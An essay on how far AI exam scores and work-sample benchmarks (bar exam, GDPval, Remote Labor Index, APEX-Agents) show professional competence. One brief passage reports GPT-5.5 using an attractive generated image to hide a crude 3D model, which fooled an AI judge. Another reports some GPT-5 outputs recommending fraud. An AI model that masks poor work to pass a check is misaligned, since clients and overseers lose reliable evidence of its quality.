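Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A spelling test has high construct validity for spelling but low for literary talent, even though most good writers would do well on it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

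Michael Kane, an American expert on testing, treats validity as an argument. For Kane, an interpretation of a score is valid only if every inference between the test taker's answers and the final decision is plausible. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to this approach, lists four inferences. Each can fail for an AI:

| Inference | What it assumes | How it can fail for an AI |
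|---|---|---|
| Scoring | the marks reflect the quality of the answers | graders lack training or know which answers the AI wrote |
| Generalisation | the test taker would do about as well on similar questions | the AI saw these questions, or close copies, in training |
| Extrapolation | people who do well on such questions do well in practice | the job needs abilities that the exam leaves out and the AI lacks |
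| Decision | the performance is good enough for the purpose | the pass mark suits a beginner, but the purpose is to replace experts |

In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner, Kane, then director of research at the organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam, explained that licensing is meant to protect the public from unprepared beginners, not to rank candidates or guarantee excellent service. He added that above the level a new lawyer needs, greater mastery of the tested skills doesn't necessarily lead to better work. A high percentile on such an exam is therefore weak evidence that anyone, human or AI, practises law better than most lawyers, which is the kind of comparison the 2026–2027 claim makes.

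### Why examiners leave out most of the work

Kane gives practical reasons for licensing lawyers without watching them work. Real cases can take months, put clients at risk and differ from one candidate to the next. People's performance also varies a great deal between similar tasks. Kane cites an attempt by American medical examiners to grade students as they treated real patients. After three years of work on the method, two observers who each watched the same student in a different situation agreed no more often than by chance. A fair test of real work would need many cases and many graders for every candidate, which would be very expensive.

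Examiners therefore cut the work into small pieces that each have a clearly best answer. A trial may last for weeks, but an exam question about one takes a minute. The candidate reads what the prosecutor has just asked a witness and picks the best of four responses. Examiners also leave out routine work such as scheduling and keeping records.

Professional exams can leave out parts of the job because candidates must meet other requirements too. A law school, for example, can set a project that takes months. *CPA exam score and auditors' salaries*, by Ortín-Ángel, Sundgren and Millán, reports that auditors in Sweden need a degree and at least three years of practical experience before they may sit the exam. Examiners also don't check whether candidates can follow a telephone conversation or remember what a client told them last week, because nearly all adults can.

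Kane calls the skills in a bar exam "necessary, but not sufficient". Knowing contract law doesn't make someone a good negotiator, but a lawyer who doesn't know it puts clients at risk. Some of the exam's content may not even be necessary. *Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Scott and colleagues, cites a small experiment in which 16 practising attorneys, all rated "super lawyers", took a simulated multiple-choice bar exam. None would have passed. They had no reason to try hard, but they were evidently doing their jobs without much of what the exam covers.

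### How well scores predict performance among people

Scott et al. compared the scores of 524 new Nevada lawyers on their first attempt at the bar exam with ratings by supervisors, colleagues and judges. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher, the gap between an average candidate and one who beats five in six, were rated 4% higher by judges, 2% higher by supervisors and no higher by colleagues.

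Nevada Lawyer (2023) reported that multiple-choice scores on the bar exam had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with lawyers' effectiveness. According to UC Law SF (2025), the Nevada Supreme Court used the findings to overhaul its licensing system. *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025) describes the new system, which includes supervised work with clients.

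"Negligible" may be too harsh. Overall exam scores explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, which means a correlation of at most 0.35 (√0.12). Many of the tests that employers use to choose staff do no better. Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists average correlations with job performance that the psychologist Paul Sackett and his colleagues calculated from earlier research. They are 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability. At a correlation of 0.40, about 63% of people who score above the median on the test also perform above the median at work. A test with that correlation is useful to a firm that hires hundreds of people, but it is a poor guide to how well any one of them will perform.

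The simulated legal tasks were the most realistic part of the Nevada exam, but candidates' scores on them explained at most 3% of the variation in ratings, compared with up to 10% for the multiple-choice questions. This may be because luck affects scores more on a couple of long tasks than on 200 short questions.

Medicine has the best evidence in favour of exams, because researchers can count deaths instead of asking for opinions. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked doctors' scores on the US licensing exam to the records of 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, a patient's odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower. At the death rate in the data, that is about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of about 27. Differences between doctors accounted for only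 about 5% of the variation in mortality, so no exam could have predicted much of it.

A larger study looked at an exam that doctors take later, after finishing their hospital training. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) reports that patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors had no such link with deaths. Both studies come from organisations that run the exams and so have an interest in showing that the exams work, but deaths leave little room for favourable interpretation.

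The medical results also cast some doubt on studies that measure good work by ratings. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* lists national results from emergency medicine in which licensing scores had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.12 with supervisors' ratings, with the lowest for professionalism and communication. *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted by the United States Medical* reports a similar result at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. If supervisors can't tell which doctors lose fewer patients, the correlations may be low partly because the ratings are inaccurate, and the same could be true in Nevada.

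In accounting, researchers have mostly judged competence by pay and promotion. *Is professional exam performance associated with career success for Big 4 auditors?* (Fredriksson, Hay and colleagues, 2025) followed 476 auditors at Finland's largest firms. Men with better scores earned more and were more likely to become partners, but for women the link was weak or absent, although they did about as well on the exam. In Sweden, Ortín-Ángel and colleagues found that scores correlated with pay after the results came out but not before. The exam may have revealed skill that employers had missed, or employers may have rewarded the results themselves. Pay and promotion measure good work less directly than patients' survival does in medicine.

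All these studies are limited to people who eventually passed, because only they get to practise. If exam scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all candidates, and only the top half passed, the correlation among those who passed would be about 0.33, because their scores would be closer together. Researchers can correct for this, but *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, by Sackett and colleagues, describes flaws in earlier corrections and lowers the estimated correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. The true correlation for a licensing exam is therefore uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero or close to one.

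An AI doesn't need a licence to attempt old case files under supervision, so researchers can test systems that fail an exam as well as those that pass. They don't have to rely on the exam to predict how an AI would do at work.

### Exam skill without the rest

People who do well on exams tend to have other abilities too, because the same habits and experience produce both. A student who works hard, reads carefully and spends years around lawyers will learn the rules of evidence and also how to run a meeting. A language model learns the rules mostly from text, and its other abilities depend on what else its training included. A correlation between exam scores and other abilities in people therefore needn't hold for AI systems.

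Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, accept that passing a professional exam shows a person can do the job, but not that it shows an AI can. They argue that an AI's good score on the bar exam doesn't show that it can advise a nervous client or exercise judgement in an ambiguous situation. They go too far when they say that for AI such a test measures only performance on the test itself. An AI that had learned only exam answers could not have translated Bun's half-million lines of code into another programming language, as Claude did under one engineer's supervision.

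Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful version of the argument in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2023. They wrote that a language model has seen so many similar questions that it can manage with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. Professional exams also place too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little on practical skills. An exam that suits people may therefore exaggerate an AI's ability even if nobody has cheated.

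It is less clear how far this still applies, because models now reason at length before they answer and have solved problems whose answers nobody knew. The point about knowledge holds up better. A bar exam is closed-book for people, but a model has absorbed so many books in training that it can in effect take the exam open-book. It can therefore easily produce some of what the exam treats as a sign of years of study.

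### How GPT-4's 90th percentile became the 48th

The Uniform Bar Exam is scored out of 400, with half the points for multiple-choice questions and half for written answers. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted that score for the sake of argument and examined what percentile it represented. No official percentiles exist, and OpenAI didn't say how it had arrived at its percentile figure. A footnote by the researchers who ran the test mentions a chart from "a recent exam administration", and the only matching chart Martínez found came from February exams in Illinois.

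That is an unusually weak group. Most people take the bar exam in July, after law school, and many who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score in February was about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against stronger groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
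|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last drop comes from excluding the candidates who failed. Out of every 100 first-time candidates, about 62 scored below GPT-4. About 31 of those 62 scored below 270, the most common pass mark, and so failed. This leaves about 69 who passed, 31 of whom, or 45%, scored below GPT-4. Martínez also gives the figure as 48%, the value in his tables for a score of 300. Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers and compares them with a different group of people.

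Those who passed are the most relevant of these groups to the 2026–2027 claim, because the claim is about people who know the work. Practising lawyers would be a better comparison, but they don't retake the exam. OpenAI's figure wasn't false for February candidates, but few readers would have guessed that "test takers" meant a group in which most people had failed before. VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion.

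Martínez also examined the score itself. When he repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right on average, practically the same as the original 75.7%. The written answers were not graded as they are in the official exam. Official graders train for the task, follow a detailed guide for each question and practise on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. Lawyers on the research team graded GPT-4's answers by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland. They reported no official guide or grading training, and at first they knew which answers came from GPT-4. The 140 points, and the 15th percentile that follows from them, are therefore uncertain.

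The wording of the instructions mattered too. When simply asked to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, which put it at the 48th percentile among those who passed. With carefully written instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5% right and reached the 82nd. This gain of 8.6 percentage points moved it up 34 percentiles because most candidates' scores are close together, so a percentile alone can make a small difference look large.

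### Where models stand now

GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its essays are poor evidence of what current AI can do. According to Riemer and Peter, AI chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests by January 2026, so researchers had begun to write much harder ones. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the 2,500 questions in one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers rejected any that leading AI models could already answer. OpenAI's o1 got 8% right in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 38.3% a year later. The exam's creators caution that a high score alone would not suggest AGI.

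The choice of comparison group matters less as scores on an ordinary licensing exam rise. A bar exam score of 370 out of 400 is at the 99th percentile even among people who passed. The dispute over GPT-4 would hardly arise for a model with that score, and any doubt about whether the model could do a lawyer's job would be almost entirely about whether exam performance carries over to practice.

A pass also becomes less informative once every good model passes. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model can do a lawyer's work. If a model that can do the work passes the exam 98% of the time and one that can't passes 90% of the time, a pass raises your estimate only to about 11%, while a failure lowers it to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a failure can be more informative than a pass, which is similar to Kane's point that the tested skills are necessary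 but not sufficient.

Vishwanath and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2026 that general-purpose models did better on medical benchmarks than AI tools built for clinical use. The blog post *A bitter lesson for medicine, or a benchmark problem?* objects that the comparison hardly tested what the clinical tools are for. The objection seems fair, because a tool that gives short answers with citations may lose marks for brevity even though a busy doctor might prefer such answers.

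### Leaked questions

A student who sees an exam paper the night before is disqualified, however good their answers are. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* uses such cases to explain that a score has meaning only through the inferences it supports. Language models' training text often includes old exam questions and their answers.

The clearest early example comes from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He found that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems he tried from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor found that it could regularly solve easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, without access to the internet.

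OpenAI checked for leaks by searching the training data for three random 50-character passages from each exam question. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed, which is how teachers often reuse questions. They suspected leaks in most of the exams OpenAI had used, but not in the bar exam, which seemed to be new. The bar exam's multiple-choice questions were official ones that the examiners had released for sale. A model is less likely to have seen those than questions anyone can read for free, but it could have.

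Memorising a modest share of an exam's questions can raise an AI's rank considerably. Suppose an AI can answer 70.9% of new questions, which was GPT-4's score with minimal instructions. If it had also memorised about one question in six, its score would rise to 75.6%, and its rank among people who passed would rise from the 48th to the 69th percentile. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-4.

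Memorisation can also be partial. In 2023 an older version of ChatGPT answered a business-school question correctly but failed when someone changed details that wouldn't have confused a person. A reader who gave the altered question to GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly every time. Better models may depend less on the exact wording, but the only way to be sure is to test them on unpublished questions or on questions written after their training ended.

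### Clear questions, no clients

An exam question includes all the relevant facts and usually few others, and the candidate knows that it has an answer. A client may leave out the most important fact because it is embarrassing, or bring a box of papers that contradict one another. The lawyer has to work out what the question is before answering it. *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* lists advising clients, investigating facts, researching new issues and negotiating with opponents among the essential tasks that a two-day written exam can't test. The Uniform Bar Exam also doesn't cover the law of any particular state, so a lawyer has to learn that separately.

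GPT-4 got about a quarter of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions wrong and still did better than most people who passed. In legal practice, a single wrong answer can lose a client their house. A sensible new lawyer who isn't sure looks up the rule or asks a colleague, but exams don't test whether an AI does the same when it should.

GPT-4 did worst on the essays, the part of the bar exam closest to daily legal work. In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez says this suggests that language models struggle more with tasks that resemble what lawyers do. In Nevada, however, essay scores predicted lawyers' ratings less well than multiple-choice scores did, so it isn't obvious that the essays are the better guide to competence.

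Several American states now share these doubts about using the exam to assess human lawyers. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) argues that the bar exam's emphasis on speed and memorisation has little in common with legal practice. Oregon lets some graduates qualify through supervised work and a portfolio, and Minnesota, Connecticut, Delaware and New Mexico are considering alternatives to the exam. Meeting a requirement like Oregon's, with real clients and a lawyer checking the work, would be much stronger evidence of an AI's competence than passing the written exam.

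AI benchmarks in general have the same weaknesses. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% took material from human exams or other existing sources. Only 53.4% offered evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

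Testing AI with an exam written for people can miss a weakness that nobody thought to look for. Contestants in the American mathematics competition AIME can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a good AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which language models have had trouble with.

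### What rising scores do show

There are good reasons to take exam scores seriously. GPT-3.5, the model in the original ChatGPT, scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time bar candidates, and GPT-4 scored at the 62nd. GPT-4 was also far more useful, and later models have improved at both exams and work. Someone who dismissed the rising scores because exams are artificial would have greatly underestimated the programming agents of 2025 and 2026.

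One explanation is that many tests partly measure a general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to check this. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities. Statisticians can then estimate a hidden factor that explains what the scores have in common. If such a factor also helps models do office work, a model with higher exam scores will usually do that work better.

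In One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, Ethan Mollick compared ten language models' scores on MMLU, a hard multiple-choice quiz on many subjects, with how often users preferred each model's answer to a rival's. The correlation was 0.89, far higher than any between exam scores and job performance in people. With only ten models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.97. Some of the correlation must also come from newer models, which tend to be better at everything, and users' preferences are not a direct measure of the quality of work.

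Mollick also describes an experiment closer to practice, in which actors playing 149 patients exchanged text messages with either a primary care doctor or Google's medical language model. Specialists who read the conversations rated the AI higher on 28 of 32 qualities and equal to the doctors on the other four. The actors preferred it on 24 of 26, including measures of empathy. The text format favored the model, since doctors are used to examining patients, but the result is still evidence that the model's abilities went beyond exam knowledge.

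If exam scores correlate with usefulness among AI models, a model with a higher score is probably more useful than one with a lower score, but the correlation doesn't show that either is as competent as a person with the same score. For example, a model that scores at the 90th percentile might work only as well as a lawyer at the 20th, and a higher-scoring model only as well as a lawyer at the 40th. The scores would rank the two models correctly but exaggerate how well each of them works. The 2026–2027 claim compares AI with people, and exam scores can't establish that comparison without evidence from the work itself.

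### A checklist for "AI passes X exam"

1. Which people does the percentile refer to? Experienced professionals are the best comparison, and candidates who have failed before are among the worst. If a report doesn't name the group, ignore the percentile.
2. Could the AI have seen the questions? Look for an exam that is newer than the AI's training data or that nobody has published. A search for identical passages is not enough.
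3. Who marked the written answers? The graders should use the official guide and not know which answers came from an AI.
4. How did the AI do on each part? A high total can hide poor results on the tasks that most resemble the job.
5. What help did the AI have? Worked examples, internet access and repeated attempts can all raise a score, so a report should give the result without them too.
6. How well do scores predict good work among people? If the correlation is 0.3 or 0.4, even a human candidate's score is only a rough guide.
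7. What else must people do to qualify? If they need three years of supervised practice, ask whether anyone has tested the AI on similar work.
8. Do AI systems that clearly can't do the job also pass? If so, a pass is hardly evidence that this one can.
9. What does the report want you to conclude? A pass may be a good reason to try the AI on supervised work. Replacing a professional requires results from the job itself, including how often the AI fails and whether anyone notices.

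## How AI does on samples of real office work

A work sample is a test made of real or realistic job tasks, judged as an employer or client would judge them. For example, researchers might ask an AI to write a market report, then have people who write such reports professionally judge the result. Work samples are much better evidence of what AI can do than exams are, because they reveal failures that exams can't, such as a file that won't open or a report that is half missing. This advantage is specific to AI, since among human applicants, work samples predict job performance no better than tests of job knowledge do.

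Work samples differ in how much of the job they include. In the simplest, the AI produces one well-specified document. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this kind, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader one run at MIT. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole freelance projects. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, simulates an office whose computers are full of irrelevant files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares APEX-Agents with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The most realistic tests take place in a working office or hospital.

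| | GDPval | MIT study | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks; experts graded 220 | 6,648 tasks | 240 projects | 480 tasks |
| Source of the tasks | professionals with 14 years' experience on average | the US government's O*NET list | freelancers' past work | bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers |
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | mostly 1 to 10 hours | 29 hours on average | 2 hours on average |
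| Judges | experts in the same occupation | workers with relevant experience | three human evaluators | an AI with a checklist |
| Success | at least as good as the professional's work | usable without edits | at least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client | the facts on the checklist are right |
| Early score | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 60% (spring 2024) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 30% (February 2026) |
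| Later score | 84.9% (April 2026) | above 70% (summer 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | |

### GDPval and the single document

For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP, and from each sector chose about five mainly digital occupations whose workers together earn the most. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and look up the relevant World Health Organization standards.

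Experts compared unlabelled human and AI versions of the same work, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The test wasn't perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes included its own name in its work.

In the first GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, do not include GDPval. OpenAI has since built a second version of GDPval from longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. On that version, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

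The score of 84.9% can't be compared directly with the scoring rule for the end of 2027, which requires AI to beat 90% of professionals at tasks that fill 90% of the hours. The score includes ties, which count under the rule only on tasks where good workers make practically no mistakes. It is also an average, which can hide tasks that AI does poorly. An AI that always wins at 70% of the tasks and wins half the time at the rest averages 85%, and it meets the 90% standard at 70% of the tasks. An AI that wins 85% of the time at every task has the same average but doesn't meet the standard at any of them.

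Disagreement between judges probably makes the best models look worse than they are. Any two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls every score towards 50%, so a model better than nearly every professional could still score well below 100%.

Layout may have influenced the judges too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint files and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text. The Decoder suspects that judges favored neat formatting even where the content was no better. The gap may also exist because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out.

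Other experts also rated how bad GPT-5's losing entries were. They most often judged the work acceptable but worse than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, for mistakes such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so up to about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic. At that upper limit, an employee who delivered one piece of work every working day would make a catastrophic mistake about every eleven weeks.

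Somebody therefore has to check the work, which limits how much time AI can save. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's attempt, while GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes. If the professional has to redo the 61% of tasks that the AI gets wrong, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With a success rate of 85%, it would be about 2.3 times as fast. Even an AI that never failed would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast if every document still needed a full review.

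### Usable without edits in the MIT study

The MIT researchers covered far more occupations but asked for less work on each task. They started from the O*NET list and used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Each of 41 models answered some of the questions, and workers with experience of the task rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A 7 means "minimally sufficient", so the manager could use the answer as it is. An 8 matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better.

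| Standard | Success rate, all 41 models | Projected for the best models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60.0% | 88–97% |
| Average worker or better (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27.0% | 78–91% |

The projections come from a July 2026 revision. In April, Fortune had reported the first version's estimates of 65% at the minimal standard in late 2025 and 80–95% by 2029. Mertens and colleagues consider their projections an upper bound because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have.

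AI would reach a 90% success rate later at a higher standard because it starts further away, even though it improves faster. The study's growth rates imply that a model's odds of success rise about 1.4-fold a year at the minimal standard and 1.6-fold at the highest. If a leading model met the minimal standard on 70% of tasks in summer 2025, its odds of 7:3 would have to grow 3.9-fold to reach 9:1, or 90%, which would take until 2029. If it met the highest standard on 40% of tasks, its odds of 2:3 would have to grow 13.5-fold, which would take until early 2031.

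At the end of 2027, the same model would meet the minimal standard on roughly 84% of tasks and the highest on 67%. The data end before Anthropic's recent acceleration, so these figures may be too low. If progress had been twice as fast since summer 2025, they would be about 93% and 86%. Even then, the AI would fall just short of beating an average worker at 90% of the tasks, and the scoring rule is stricter, requiring it to beat nine workers in ten.

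MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) begins with Amodei's forecast from Davos, then describes the worry that AI could improve in sudden surges and take workers by surprise. On METR's tasks, an AI's chance of success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a better model can quickly move a whole range of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success. Mertens and colleagues call this a "crashing wave".

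The results fit a "rising tide" rather than a wave. When a task took people ten times as long, AI's success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points, from 60% to 53%. Newer models did better than older ones by similar amounts on short and long tasks. If this is right, office workers will see AI get steadily better at most of what they do over several years. That is less alarming than a wave, but it would leave workers with fewer unaffected tasks to switch to.

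AI can be unreliable even when the slope is shallow. During the study period, the best models could reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take up to about five minutes. This is in the same range as Naam's estimates for agents at Google and OpenAI.

The study also left out much of what makes office work difficult. Every question contained all the information needed to answer it, and the researchers told the models to write no more than 700 words. They think this limit would, if anything, have hurt performance on long tasks, but it could also have made those tasks easier, because work that takes a person a week seldom fits in 700 words. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, so AI did not do best in the occupations with the most paperwork.

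### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses work that people had already done, mostly for real clients. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects had cost $633 on average. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

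Three evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Of the AI's submissions, 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted or unusable files. Some had more than one of these problems.

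In spring 2026 the best published success rate on these projects was still only 4.2%. Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Fable 5 has had two successors since July, so the best models of December 2026 would probably score higher.

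Some of the gain came from a better test setup. In the first tests the agents had one hour and little useful software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. The later setup is a fairer test of what AI can do, but the change makes the early scores a poor starting point for a trend. Brand and Burnham report that agents already had more time and software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%, so most of the later gain probably came from better models and the added critic.

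### A simulated office

APEX-Agents simulates office work in which people have to find what they need among everything else on the company's computers, whereas freelancers usually get it in a brief. In one task, a lawyer has to decide whether a data leak exposed personal data under European law. The relevant documents are mixed in with files about another client and laws from outside Europe. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%.

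This may underestimate how well AI would do at typical work, because Mercor deliberately made the tasks harder for AI. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the software around the models hurt their performance. It offered 79 tools, many of which only repackaged tools the models had already learned to use.

Using an AI judge is a possible weakness. When the Center for AI Safety tried one on freelance projects, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an attractive picture from an image generator to hide how crude its 3D model was, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see this. AI judges are probably more reliable on APEX-Agents, where they mostly check facts in short written answers.

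Newer tests of professional work are stricter about mistakes. On a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, one material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score for an assignment to zero. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its new model passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. In a test on real spreadsheets and financial reports, OpenAI's model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). An employer who asked each question once would then get wrong answers to about 9% of them, and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

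### How one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The earlier GPT-5.2 scored 71% and 2.5%. Scores on the two tests differ so much that someone quoting only one could make AI look either very capable or barely capable.

Task length explains only part of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The average freelance project on the Index takes a person 29 hours, about as long as four GDPval tasks. GPT-5.5 would still succeed at four GDPval tasks in a row about 52% of the time (0.849⁴). Models did best on GDPval tasks of up to two hours, but on the Remote Labor Index the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. AI failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some that would take a person hours, such as digital art.

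Missing context probably explains little of this gap, because the freelance briefs, like GDPval's full instructions, contained everything needed for the job. Missing context does matter in real offices, though. When OpenAI cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required.

File formats are a more likely cause. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Freelance projects often need 3D models, animation or edited sound, and AI has trouble judging whether such work looks or sounds good. The few projects that early agents completed were mostly sound editing, image generation, report writing and charts made with code.

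Mistakes also count differently in the two tests. On GDPval, a document with a mistake can still win if the human version is worse, and the judges don't know which is which. In the freelance test, evaluators compare the AI's work with a reference that they know a professional made. A single serious flaw, such as a clumsy 3D model in a ring design with beautiful pictures, can make the whole project unacceptable to a client, with no partial credit for the rest.

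GDPval's mix of tasks is more like the work of an insurance office than the freelance test's, which includes animating advertisements, but the freelance test's standard is closer to how a client decides whether to pay. Applying that standard to GDPval's documents would probably give a score between those of the two tests.

### Twenty steps in a row

LeCun's argument that errors multiply also applies to whole projects. Suppose a project has 20 independent steps, and an AI must get every one right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the project 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the project 82% of the time. A gain of four percentage points, which would be hard to notice on a single step, more than doubles the number of completed projects.

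Error correction changes this a great deal. Suppose the AI notices some of its mistakes and tries each of those steps once more, with the same chance of success as before:

| Success per step | No correction | Notices 20% of its mistakes | Notices 80% of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 44% | 79% |
| 99% | 82% | 85% | 96% |

An AI that gets 95% of steps right and notices most of its mistakes does almost as well as one that gets 99% right and never checks. Checking also helps in practice. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and look for faults before submitting them. It then inspected its work in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. This and other simple changes to the instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. The Center for AI Safety found that a separate AI critic improved agents' freelance work because the agents were too optimistic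 about their own work.

But an AI can only correct mistakes it can detect. A model that can't judge a 3D shape will approve a bad one, and so will a critic built from the same model. Correction should help most with code and calculations, which are easy to check, and least with design or with advice whose quality only becomes clear later.

The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful, as OpenAI's internal data already suggested. If success rates multiplied across steps, a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a certain length would succeed at only 0.6% of tasks ten times as long (0.6¹⁰). The MIT study found 53%. The multiplication is a useful warning about processes with no checks, but a poor way to forecast when AI will manage long projects.

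### Medicine, from simulated cases to a real clinic

Medicine, though not office work, offers good evidence about AI performance at two very different levels of realism. In October 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from Microsoft AI, described a study in the journal Science of a system called MAI-DxO. The AI and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, which is much closer to medical practice than answering an exam question that supplies all the facts.

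| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

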